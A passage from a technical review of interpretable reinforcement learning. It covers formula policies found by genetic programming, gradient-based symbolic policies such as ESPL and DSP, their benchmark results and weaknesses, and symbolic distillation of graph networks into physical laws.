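where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and θ' and ρ' are their velocities. It has 13 nodes. The sign of ρ looks wrong at first, because when the cart is too far to the right, the formula pushes it further right. But this push tips the pole to the left, and the larger θ term then drives the cart left to catch it. A standard method from control theory, the linear-quadratic regulator, produced 38.8θ + 10.1θ' + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ' from the same data. All the signs agree, and both formulas weight the angle between three and four times as heavily as the angular velocity.

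### The industrial benchmark

The third task, the industrial benchmark, was much harder. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* that academic groups rarely get access to industrial data and that the usual test problems have little in common with a real plant. Their benchmark is a free simulator that combines difficulties they had met in practice but does not model any particular machine.

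At every step, the controller can adjust three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. It can't change the setpoint p, which stands for an outside influence such as the load on a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine. The reward is −(consumption) − 3 × (fatigue), and the two pull in opposite directions. With velocity v and gain g, the running cost is

exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100),

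and the basic level of fatigue is

30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01g²,

or zero if this is negative. With p, v and g all at 50, the running cost is 70 and the basic fatigue 61. Raising the velocity to 60 cuts the fatigue to 50 but increases the cost to 105.

The controller's actions affect consumption after a delay, because consumption reflects the running costs of five to nine steps earlier, plus random noise that grows with consumption. Several variables that influence the result are hidden. The best shift setting keeps changing, and a good controller has to follow it in cycles. The world model therefore received the last 30 observations of six variables, or 180 numbers. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used it to test a hybrid of a PID controller and a neural agent.

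A formula policy for this task consists of three equations, one for each setting. Hein and colleagues give examples with a combined complexity of 21 to 29, compared with 43,617 for the neural policy. Separate runs again produced similar equations. For example, all the equations for shift combined the setpoint with the value of shift two to four steps earlier.

| Task | Penalty of the network in the world model | Penalty of the evolved formulas in the world model | Result on the original simulator |
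|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | 41.8 (median, complexity 5 or more) | Copying nearly as good as direct search |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | 27.5 or lower (median, complexity 13 or more) | Evolved formulas beat the network from complexity 11 |
| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | Median worse than the network, one run slightly better | Evolved formulas beat the network from complexity 11, copied formulas failed |

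The paper's clearest result is that copying the network failed on the industrial benchmark. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each of the network's three outputs and combined those with the lowest total error, but this procedure did not test whether the three formulas worked together as a controller. GPRL scored all three equations together by the return they earned.

### Did the network exploit the world model?

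Surprisingly, a formula with 13 nodes can beat a neural network. Hein and colleagues say this is because the network had overfitted to the world model and exploited its inaccuracies, while the formulas were too simple to do so.

Every learned model predicts returns that are too high for some policies and too low for others, so a search that keeps the policies with the best predicted returns will tend to keep overrated ones. Suppose ten policies all have a true penalty of 10, and the model's estimates are off by up to 2 in either direction. The top-ranked policy may then have an estimated penalty near 8, though it is no better than the rest. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this happens in regions with little data, where a policy can have an excellent predicted return and then perform very poorly on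 the real system. A policy with many adjustable weights has more ways of reaching such regions than a short formula does.

It is less certain whether this happened in the 2017 experiments. Each task had only one neural policy, compared with ten runs of GPRL, and another network might have done better. The final tests used different starting states as well as different dynamics, so the network could have lost its lead because it was too closely adapted to the training states, even if the world model had been perfect.

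The group's 2020 paper gives better evidence. It compares several controllers on the pole task, all based on the same 10,000 recorded transitions:

| Controller | Penalty in the world model | Penalty on the original simulator | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Best formulas from GPRL | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
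| PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

The figures for the planner, the neural policy and GPRL are averages over ten runs. At each step, the planner searches the world model for the best sequence of pushes and carries out the first push, rather than following a fixed policy. It did far better than everything else in the table when tested in the world model, but far worse on the simulator. This is strong evidence that unrestricted optimisation exploits the model's errors.

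The evidence that the neural policy exploited the world model is mixed. The policy was slightly better than the formulas in the world model and slightly worse on the simulator, as in 2017. With ten runs each and small standard errors, one badly trained network is unlikely to explain this. But the PID controller, which Hein and colleagues tuned by a standard manual recipe without optimising its return, lost just as much as the neural policy when it moved to the simulator. The linear-quadratic regulator, which they computed without the neural world model, lost 0.78. Most of the neural policy's loss therefore probably arose because the world model overestimated how well every controller would perform. Exploitation may explain the remaining 0.2 or so, which is enough to account for the change in ranking. A different world model might also give a different result, and the ten runs can't rule this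 out because they all relied on the same data.

Formulas can overfit to the world model too. The 13-node formula above had a penalty of 2.00 in the world model and 2.73 on the simulator. The best formulas of any complexity averaged 1.88 and 2.71. Allowing greater complexity lowered the penalty by 0.12 in the world model but by only 0.02 on the simulator. An engineer who chose from the Pareto front using only the world model's figures would end up with a longer formula that performed almost no better on the simulator.

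Neural policies can also be protected against model errors. Swazinna and colleagues average a policy's predicted return over several world models and penalise it for state-action pairs unlike the recorded data. They report that their method beat other ways of learning from fixed data in almost all their tests, which included the industrial benchmark. The neural policies that lost to formulas had no such protection, so comparing formulas with protected networks would better show whether simplicity itself gives formulas an advantage.

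### A simulated reactor and a physical cart

The group also developed a variant for experts who prefer rules to equations. In *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018) evolved fuzzy rules, which are "if-then" statements that can apply to varying degrees. In the 2020 comparison, these rules had a penalty of 2.80 on the simulator, close to the formulas' 2.71.

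The application closest to industry is the simulated chemical reactor in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021), which Siemens supplies as a template for its process control software. The reactor turns a raw material into a polymer and has to stay at a set temperature. Keeping it there is difficult because the reaction releases heat, so the controller must both heat and cool. The standard template uses a PID controller with a constant target.

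For safety and acceptance, Hein and Labisch kept the PID controller and let GPRL find a formula that adjusts its target. They collected data from 100 production runs, changing the target once in each run, at a random time and within the permitted range of 352 to 365 kelvin. This is a cautious way to explore that a plant operator might accept. A recurrent neural network trained on the data served as the world model. On the resulting Pareto front, performance hardly improved from complexity 10 onwards. After discussion with experts on the process, they chose a formula of complexity 9. They print it in rescaled units, but in kelvin it amounts to

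target = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.5,

where S is the temperature the operator wants, T is the present temperature and T₃₀ is the temperature 30 seconds ago. Suppose the operator wants 358 kelvin and the reactor has warmed from 346 to 350 in the last 30 seconds. The formula then sets the target to 358 + 8 − 4 − 6.5 = 355.5. It asks for more heat when the reactor is too cold and for less when the reactor is already warming quickly, much like two of the three terms in a PID controller. The 6.5 lowers the target all the time, perhaps to offset the heat of the reaction.

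The complexity of 9 depends on how the formula is written. In the published program code, it is T₃₀ − 2(T − S) − 1, in rescaled units, which has nine nodes. The paper's equation expands the bracket to give T₃₀ − 2T + 2S − 1, which has eleven nodes.

Hein and Labisch tested the formula at four temperatures. It reduced the deviation from the desired temperature by 33.5% at 358 kelvin, 37.7% at 362 and 30.1% at 365. At 352, the reduction was only 0.3%, because the target was not allowed to go below 352 and the reactor stayed too warm. These are useful improvements over the standard template, but the test included no neural policy, so it doesn't show whether the short formula performs worse than one. The final test also ran on a simulator, and the researchers note that a production plant would need additional safety logic and a way to switch between manual and automatic control.

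The group did run one formula on a physical machine, a small cart with a pole and cheap, noisy sensors. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 transitions. From these, GPRL found

force = 25θ − θ₉ / (0.65 + θ'₈) + ρ₇ + ρ'₁,

where the small numbers show how many time steps old each measurement is. Hein and colleagues report that this formula, from their first attempt, balanced the pole, but they give no success rate. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it divides by zero if θ'₈ is −0.65. An engineer can then check whether the pole ever moves that fast, or limit the force to be safe. Finding a similar weakness in a neural policy would take many tests.

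None of these papers reports a formula policy controlling a working plant. Such a test would also be harder to interpret than a simulation. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, a learned controller ran stably on a factory's real energy system, but its starting conditions depended on what the factory was doing at the time, which made its return hard to compare with the rule-based controller's.

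### World models that are formulas

In GPRL, the policy is readable but the world model is a set of neural networks. An engineer can check the rule but can't see why the model predicted that it would work. The world model can also be a formula, as in the cart-pole experiment with EQL. Derner and colleagues built such a model with genetic programming. They predicted each state variable with a weighted sum of evolved expressions and set the weights by least squares, as Kubalík and colleagues did for value functions.

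They first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot with known equations. If the robot faces in the direction φ and drives at speed v, its horizontal position p changes in each step of 0.05 seconds to p + 0.05·v·cos(φ). From 100 samples, the search found

1.0·p + 0.0499998879·v·cos(φ).

The conditions were favourable because the data was free of noise and the building blocks included cosine. Errors were larger when the researchers allowed only one expression per variable, because genetic programming then had to find all the constants itself.

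The method also works on larger systems. Derner and colleagues modelled a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables and six motor inputs. A single search took up to 20 minutes, compared with about three minutes for a system with one variable. Kubalík and colleagues' value functions required a grid of states that grew exponentially with the number of variables, but a world model requires only recorded transitions. Derner and colleagues report that their formulas predicted more accurately than neural networks and local linear models in most cases. On a physical pendulum, a formula built from 100 samples was accurate enough for a reinforcement learning controller to swing the pendulum up.

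Mower and colleagues used formulas to correct the textbook equations for robot arms. They compared symbolic regression with neural networks and with SINDy, which selects a few terms from a fixed list of candidate functions. On a simulated arm with seven joints, both formula methods recovered the known physics and predicted torques better than the networks. On data from a real arm, only symbolic regression generalised well, while SINDy and the networks tended to overfit.

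The formula's form alone doesn't guarantee this. Mower and colleagues criticise an earlier friction formula for another robot arm because its data came only from slow, nearly constant movements of single joints. Nothing constrained the formula at higher speeds, so it may be badly wrong there. A policy search using such a formula as its world model could exploit the error just as it would exploit a neural network's. Unlike with a neural network, though, a person can see from the formula that, for example, the predicted friction becomes negative at high speed.

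Some recent world models are computer programs. *Code to Control* describes WorldCoder, which writes Python code that predicts the next state and reward, then plans with it. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) gives AI coding agents the source code of a simulated environment and has them write a policy from it. It calls the code a "readable world model", but its definition requires only that coding agents can examine and reason about the code. The approach also needs an environment with source code, which a gas turbine doesn't have.

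## How do neural networks and gradients help to find formula policies?

GPRL tests about a million formulas and measures only the return of each. The return shows that a formula is bad, but not which constant to change. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show which direction to adjust every weight in. Several groups have tried to bring this advantage to formula policies by using neural networks during the search. The networks generate formulas, evaluate actions or provide behaviour to copy, and in the best case the final policy is only a formula.

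### A network that proposes formulas

In *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues adapted deep symbolic regression to control. Their method, deep symbolic policy (DSP), uses the same kind of recurrent network to produce expressions symbol by symbol. Each expression controls the system for several episodes (complete runs of the task), and its score is the average return instead of the error on a data set.

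Training maximises the average score of the best formulas only:

J = average of R(f) over formulas f with R(f) ≥ R_ε

Here R(f) is the return of formula f, and R_ε is the return that only the top fraction ε of formulas reach. Suppose the network produces 1,000 formulas, ε is 5% and the fiftieth-best formula has a return of 600. A formula with a return of 900 then has a weight of 300 in the network's update, one with a return of 610 has a weight of 10, and the lower 950 have no effect. No gradient passes through the formula, so the search can use any operator, but it still gets only one number, the return, from each formula.

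A walking robot with four motors needs four formulas. If each motor had 1,000 plausible candidates, there would be a trillion combinations. DSP therefore starts with a trained neural policy, called the anchor, and replaces its outputs one at a time. While DSP searches for the first motor's formula, the anchor controls the other three motors. DSP then fixes that formula and moves on to the next motor. It scores each candidate by the return of the whole controller, not by how closely the formula copies the anchor. But it chooses the first formula for how well it works with three neural outputs that formulas will later replace. Guo, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* that this may limit the final performance.

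### Training the formula by gradient descent

Guo and colleagues' method, ESPL, needs no anchor. Its policy has a separate EQL-like network for each action, with the operators sin, cos, exp, log, multiplication and division. Every layer receives the original state and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a sine in the last layer can take an angle directly from the state.

EQL learned from correct outputs, which a policy doesn't have. ESPL instead trains a second, ordinary neural network, the critic, to estimate the return Q(s, a) that follows from taking action a in state s. The critic provides a gradient for every constant w in the formula:

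∂Q/∂w = ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂w

Under the rule a = wθ with w = 5, a pole leaning by θ = 0.1 gets a push of a = 0.5. If the critic estimates that the return would rise by 3 per unit of extra push, the gradient for w is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and training increases w. Genetic programming would have to try several values of w to find that a larger one is better. The critic can also learn from the same recorded step many times, whereas DSP uses each episode only to score one formula.

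The critic comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps actions somewhat random during training. ESPL uses another small neural network to set the amount of randomness. After training, ESPL discards both networks, and only the formula controls the system.

To make the formula short, ESPL has a path selector, which gives each connection i a probability pᵢ. In each pass, it keeps the connection with that probability and otherwise sets its weight to zero. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of connections, so the method adds the penalty

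L_select = max(Σpᵢ − l, 0)

and gradually lowers l from the total number of weights to a small target. The L1 penalty in EQL shrinks every weight, including those that the formula needs, while this one only counts them. A choice between keeping and dropping a connection has no slope, so ESPL computes the gradients from a smooth approximation of the choice. The full objective for the policy is

loss = L_SAC + α₁·L_penalty + α₂·L_select,

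where L_SAC favours actions that the critic rates highly, L_penalty discourages unsafe inputs such as a denominator near zero, and α₁ and α₂ are fixed weights. By the end, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and between 0.3% and 1.6% of the connections remain.

The selector made a large difference on the hardest tasks. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with an L1 penalty, the score on a simulated two-legged walker fell from 309 to 7.

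### How one formula lands a spacecraft

In the Lunar Lander task, a controller must set a small craft down on a pad using a main engine and two side engines. ESPL found this formula for the main engine:

a = (0.14 − 2.57v) · (0.48 − 0.68·log(0.5h)) − 1.44

Here *h* is the height and *v* is the vertical velocity, which is negative when the craft falls. The program passes *a* through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1, and the engine fires only when the result is positive.

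The first bracket grows as the craft falls faster. The second grows as the ground gets closer, from 0.95 at a height of 1 to 2.52 at a height of 0.1. The −1.44 keeps the engine off until their product is large enough. Together they set a speed limit that tightens on the way down:

| Height | Falling speed at which the engine starts |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |

The 0.14 only makes the engine start slightly earlier. The printed formula also leaves out that ESPL replaces any logarithm input below 0.001 with 0.001, because a logarithm is undefined at zero. Without this replacement, the formula could produce an error at touchdown.

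The side engines have a longer formula. With the signs rearranged, it is

b = −5.72u + 4.42·sin(2.54φ + 0.03) − 0.4 + [6.5ω + 2.13·cos(0.78·sin(4.15x − 0.05) + 1.98) + 0.98] / (4.71c + 0.77),

where u is the horizontal velocity, φ the tilt, ω the speed of rotation and x the horizontal position. The variable c is 1 if a particular leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise.

For small tilts, the sine term is about 11.2φ, so it cancels the velocity term when the tilt is roughly half the horizontal velocity. The formula therefore leans the craft against its sideways drift, and the main engine then slows the drift. The term with ω damps rotation. The cosine with a sine inside it steers the craft towards the pad. Moving the craft from x = 0 to x = 0.3 changes the fraction from 0.27 to −1.23. When the leg touches down, the denominator rises from 0.77 to 5.48, which cuts the damping and steering corrections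 to a seventh of their size.

The constants look arbitrary, but if the craft is upright and motionless above the pad, they add up to about 0.004, and the side engines stay off. A reader can work this out with a calculator.

### Scores, length and sample cost

Guo and colleagues used the eight control tasks from the DSP paper and averaged each policy's return over 1,000 episodes. The table compares the formulas with the best of seven neural algorithms on each task. The copied formulas come from deep symbolic regression on the outputs of a trained neural policy.

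| Task | Actions | Best neural policy | Copied formula | DSP | ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −145 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1 | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 1 | 893 | −19 | 892 | 890 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 277 | 56 | 261 | 284 |
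| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 2,744 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 |
| Two-legged walker | 4 | 314 | −111 | 312 | 309 |

Copying failed on every task except the mountain car, a result that agrees with what Hein and colleagues found on the industrial benchmark. The other formulas were close to the best neural policy on almost every task, even though choosing the best of seven algorithms for each task favours the neural policies. By average rank over the eight tasks, ESPL came third of ten methods, behind the neural algorithms TD3 and SAC, and DSP came fifth. The clearest loss was on the hopper, where ESPL scored 11% below the best neural policy and DSP 23% below.

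Each score comes from the best policy found in several training runs, three for ESPL and the neural algorithms and three per action for DSP. The table therefore shows how good a policy each method can find, but not how reliably it finds one.

DSP and ESPL differ most in how much training they used. DSP used 2 million episodes on each task with one action and 400,000 on each of the other three, while ESPL used between 500 and 3,000. Guo and colleagues describe this as thousands of times fewer, which is true only for the tasks with one action. On the other three, DSP used 133 to 400 times as many episodes as ESPL.

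The higher ratio may overstate the saving. ESPL's learning curves cover 500,000 steps, which the paper counts as 500 episodes, but a standard Pendulum episode lasts only 200 steps. If DSP's count refers to standard episodes, the saving on that task is about 800-fold instead of 4,000-fold. DSP's count also leaves out the episodes used to tune constants after the search, and ESPL's seems to leave out the trials used to choose its penalty strength from six values. Including either is unlikely to eliminate the gap.

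DSP's formulas are shorter, with an average length of about 8 per action compared with 13 for ESPL. These lengths count a variable and its coefficient as one item, so they don't match the complexity counts used elsewhere. For example, ESPL's CartPole rule, 17.17θ + 1.2θ', has a length of 3 in the paper but seven nodes as an expression tree. Longer formulas don't always score much higher. On the double pendulum, DSP's formula has a length of 1 and ESPL's 15, but ESPL's score is only 2% higher.

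### What the CartPole rule leaves out

Guo and colleagues also analysed whether the CartPole rule is stable. They linearly approximated the equations of motion near the upright position and computed the eigenvalues to see whether small deviations grow or shrink. Without control, one eigenvalue is positive (about 3.97), so the pole falls. With the rule, two eigenvalues are −26.34 ± 6.65i, so the pole's deviations die out quickly, and the other two are zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the system is stable.

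The conclusion is too strong, because the Hartman–Grobman theorem it relies on doesn't apply when an eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Physically, the two zeros mean that the rule doesn't contain the cart's position or velocity, so it can keep the pole upright while the cart rolls away at a constant speed. The perfect score doesn't reveal this, since an episode ends after 1,000 steps, but the position is visibly missing from the formula 17.17θ + 1.2θ'. The 13-node formula that GPRL found for a similar task includes the position.

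### A new formula for each new system

A formula tuned to one cart and pole may not work on another, so Guo and colleagues extended ESPL to families of related tasks. In this version, neural networks use a few recorded runs from a new system to generate the structure and constants of a formula for it.

They trained it on cart-poles with varying motor strengths and pole lengths, then tested it on values outside the training range. The formulas had the form c₁θ + c₂θ' plus a small constant. The coefficients tended to be larger for weaker motors and longer poles, as one would expect. Such a formula takes about four arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 184,000 for a neural policy that adapts in a similar way.

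However, the rest of the system is harder to understand. A person can read the formula but cannot tell why the networks produced those constants. For a two-legged walker, the formulas also had about 76 connections per action.

### A formula and a network that take turns

Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, train a neural policy and a formula side by side. The neural policy outputs a probability for each action and learns with REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient algorithms. Its loss is

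L = −Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ,

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, and Gₜ is the discounted reward from then on. Minimising L makes actions more probable if high rewards followed them.

In the control experiments, genetic programming started to fit formulas to the network's action probabilities at episode 400, using the states from a single episode, and repeated this every ten episodes. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the latest formula also chose the actions in every tenth episode. The network can't treat these episodes as its own, because the formula may choose the same actions with different probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each step the weight

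π_network(aₜ|sₜ) / π_formula(aₜ|sₜ).

If the network would push left with probability 0.6 and the formula does so with probability 0.3, a push left counts double. This weighting is meant to make the gradient less noisy. The correction handles one action at a time, so it doesn't fully account for the different states that the formula's earlier actions lead to.

The formula chose the actions in only 131 of the 2,000 episodes. These were the average rewards over five runs, with standard deviations:

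| Task | S-REINFORCE | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 198.1 ± 2.2 | 188.6 ± 8.1 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | −109.9 ± 46.0 | −161.5 ± 102.0 |
| Lunar Lander | −274.9 ± 83.4 | −294.7 ± 66.5 |

The CartPole result suggests a modest gain, but the difference on Lunar Lander is much smaller than the spread between runs. Neither algorithm learned to land, and Dutta and colleagues note that REINFORCE needs about 20,000 episodes for this task. The comparison doesn't include any stronger neural algorithm. Dutta and colleagues say that either the network or the formula can be used after training, but the results table gives no separate score for the formula.

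The printed formulas show why such a score would be useful. For CartPole, the probability of pushing right is 0.48 + 2θ + 0.595θ', which is easy to understand as pushing towards the side to which the pole leans or is falling. But the probability of pushing left, 0.52 − 2θ − 0.595θ', becomes negative if the pole falls quickly to the right. In that case, the researchers set it to 0.5. If applied as written, this rule gives a substantial chance of pushing the wrong way just when the pole is falling fastest.

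The Acrobot formulas depend only on the speed of the second joint. They mostly apply torque in the direction in which the joint is already turning, the same strategy as the one-node formula for the mountain car. On Lunar Lander, the average output for the side engines is

0.95 · φωc / h,

in the notation used above, with c for the other leg. In flight c is zero, so the whole expression is zero and the side engines stay off. It is therefore clear without a simulation that this formula cannot steer the craft.

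Dutta and colleagues also used the method to generate molecules, a task with 45 possible actions and 1,024 binary inputs, and fitted 45 formulas. The highest average reward was 9.5, compared with 9.2 for the original method. Importance sampling contributed little. One printed formula contains terms such as cos(s₄₀₈). Because s₄₀₈ is either 0 or 1, the cosine is a needlessly complicated way to write 1 or 0.54. To understand the formula, a chemist would also need to know which feature of the molecule each numbered input represents.

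### Choosing from a fixed list of terms

A simpler approach is to train only the weights of a fixed list of terms, as SINDy does:

a = w₁ + w₂θ + w₃θ' + w₄θ² + w₅θθ' + …

The method then sets most of the weights to zero. In 2024, Zolman and colleagues introduced SINDy-RL, which applies this idea to the world model, the reward and the policy. A neural policy trains mostly in the sparse world model, so it needs less experience on the real system, and SINDy-RL then fits a sparse formula to the trained policy. Also in 2024, Botteghi and Fasel trained a sparse polynomial policy directly instead of copying a neural one, using a neural critic and a penalty on the number of terms, as in ESPL. Their tasks were to control systems that change in space as well as time.

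A weighted sum is easier to train than a network of nested operators because each weight affects only one term. But the list has to contain the right terms, and it grows quickly. Four state variables give 35 terms up to the third degree, while the 24 variables of the two-legged walker give 2,925.

### Formulas for a radio network

In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied formula policies to a working mobile network in a laboratory building with 14 smartphones. Their system, DeRAN, divides radio capacity among mobile broadband, traffic that can't tolerate delay, and simple connected devices. They first trained a neural policy on the task, then copied it with formulas. Scoring formulas directly by their return would have meant trying many bad ones on a live network and disrupting its service.

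The policy uses 12 measurements for each phone, too many for a short formula. Experts therefore defined four concepts, such as channel quality, and listed the measurements that each could depend on. Small neural networks turn the measurements into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. Deep symbolic regression then searches for formulas that reproduce the neural policy's outputs from the four concepts. For the traffic that can't tolerate delay, one result was

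z = 1.74s + 1.26s² + 0.62sL − 0.74q,

where s is the stress on this service, L is the load and q is the channel quality. A higher z means a larger share of the capacity. The squared term makes the response stronger as stress rises. With L at 0.5, an increase in s from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.56 to z, while an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.76. A better channel lowers z, presumably because the same data then needs less capacity.

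A safety layer checks each decision before it takes effect. It corrects impossible allocations, such as shares that add up to more than the whole. If another small neural network predicts poor service, it replaces the formula's decision with an earlier one that worked in a similar situation. Lu and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Version | Reward relative to the neural policy | Nodes in the policy |
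|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78% | 56 |
| Weighted sums of the concepts instead of formulas | 74% | 34 |
| Neural network on the concepts instead of formulas | 87% | 3,217 |
| Formulas on the raw measurements | 58% | 78 |
| No safety layer | 62% | 56 |

The formula policy did about 9 percentage points worse than a neural network that used the same concepts. The formulas were only 4 points better than plain weighted sums, so most of the useful simplification happened in the concepts. The safety layer added 16 points, and it probably also explains why the full system missed its speed targets less often than the original neural policy (3.6% versus 7.4%). An operator who reads the three formulas therefore understands an important part of the controller, but not the networks that compute the concepts or predict poor service.

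DeRAN was also faster, making 99% of its decisions within 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 3.8 for the neural policy. The speed matters little here because a decision is due only every 500 milliseconds, but DeRAN cut memory use from 410 to 18 megabytes, which could matter on small devices. In a second task, deciding when a phone should switch to another cell, DeRAN used if-then rules instead of formulas and reached 87% of the neural policy's reward.

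### Actions, operators and the size of the task

| Method | Experience needed | Most actions tested | Neural parts in the final controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 400,000 to 2 million episodes | 4 | None |
| ESPL | 500 to 3,000 episodes | 4 | None |
| S-REINFORCE | 2,000 episodes in the control tasks | 45 | None if the formula is used alone |
| DeRAN | Recorded decisions of a trained policy | 3 | Concept networks and risk predictor |

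S-REINFORCE handled the most actions, but it fitted each formula to the network's probabilities and didn't show that the 45 formulas could work without the network. DeRAN also fits its formulas separately and relies on the safety layer to correct combinations that don't work. ESPL is the only one of the four that trains all its formulas together on the task, which may be why it did better than DSP on the hopper.

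The gradient-based approach is sensitive to how the operators are arranged. ESPL places more multiplications and divisions in the early layers, which raised the hopper's score from 2,317 to 2,442. With a plain layout without connections between distant layers, the walker's score fell from 309 to −12. Researchers also chose the operators to suit the task. Guo and colleagues added a soft version of "if" for a robot that had to run at different target speeds, and Dutta and colleagues gave the Lunar Lander search minimum and maximum but no cosine. Neither group tested how much worse another list would have done, so a user with an unfamiliar system has little guidance on which operators to include.

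The claim that formulas can match neural policies rests on the eight control tasks, which have 2 to 24 state variables and at most four actions. Guo and colleagues also tested ESPL in a racing simulator with 29 sensor inputs. It completed one track in 108 seconds, compared with 163 for a program copied from a neural policy and 110 for the best decision trees, but the paper gives no formula for this task. Of the eight control tasks, the hopper had the longest ESPL formulas, at almost 25 items per action, and they still scored below the best neural policy. Guo and colleagues say that formulas become harder to interpret as the task gets more complex.

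## Can part of a trained network be replaced by a formula?

A formula policy replaces a whole neural controller. Symbolic regression can also replace a single component and leave the rest of the trained network in place, a procedure known as symbolic distillation. It usually has five steps:

1. Run the network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
2. If there are too many of them for a search, compress them to a few numbers.
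3. Run symbolic regression on the recorded pairs, with a separate search for each output.
4. Choose a formula from each Pareto front.
5. Put the formulas into the network in place of the component, and measure the performance of the whole system again.

The last step is necessary because later layers can amplify a small error. Even if the system still works on the sample data, the formula may fail on other kinds of input. It may also compute the right outputs in a different way from the network.

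### Messages that turn out to be forces

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues distilled graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles, into formulas. Each graph network contains two smaller networks, a message function and a node function. The message function takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and the node function computes that particle's acceleration from the sum.

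This division makes the search much easier. Suppose a law consists of an inner and an outer function, and each could be any of a billion formulas. A search on the raw data would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. With a trained network, the researchers can record what goes into and out of each part and fit the two functions separately, which leaves two billion candidates.

However, a formula for the messages is useful only if the messages mean something. Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles and checked whether the strongest message components were linear mixtures of the true force components. One version had 100 message components and no constraint. A "bottleneck" version had only as many as the space had dimensions. Another had 100 components and an L1 penalty on their size. These were the R² values in two dimensions:

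| Simulated force | No constraint | Bottleneck | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attraction proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

All three versions predicted accelerations about equally well. On the springs, for example, their errors were 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. The constraint did not reduce accuracy there, and accuracy could not be used to tell whether the messages were readable.

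The reason that few components help is that forces add up. Call the node function φ and ignore mass. With one neighbour, φ must turn the message e₁ into the force f₁. With two neighbours, it must satisfy

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂),

so it has to be linear. If a message has as many components as a force, φ is also reversible, and every message must be a linear mixture of the force's components. With 100 components, many different messages lead to the same force, so a message can contain clutter that φ cancels out. The L1 penalty makes the clutter costly, and training shrinks the components that the prediction doesn't need. This argument assumes perfect predictions, and the penalty failed on the charges.

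For the springs, Eureqa found this formula for the strongest message component:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis and r is the total distance. Apart from small errors in the constants, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring of natural length 1 exerts a force proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) along one axis and Δy(1 − 1/r) along the other, so the message is a mixture of the two. Nobody had told the network what a force was.

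### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and cosmologists would like to predict how dense the matter is around a halo from the halos nearby. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. With the L1 penalty, only one message component stayed active, and the search gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

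Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and the C's are constants. The sum eᵢ adds up the masses of neighbouring halos, giving less weight to distant ones. The hand-designed formula adds up only the mass within 20 distance units. The new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for the hand-designed one. But it also has seven constants instead of three, and a cosmologist might have closed some of the gap by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one.

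To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and distilled it again. The search found a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants to the remaining halos and then tested both models on the dense ones:

| Model | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
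| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data and much more accurate outside it. This is a good result for cosmology, but the formula does not describe the network well on the dense halos. The network's predictions there are off by 0.142 on average and the formula's by 0.089, so the two must differ by at least 0.053 on average. The formula's constants contribute to this difference, because the researchers fitted them to the data instead of the network's outputs.

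### Software for any component

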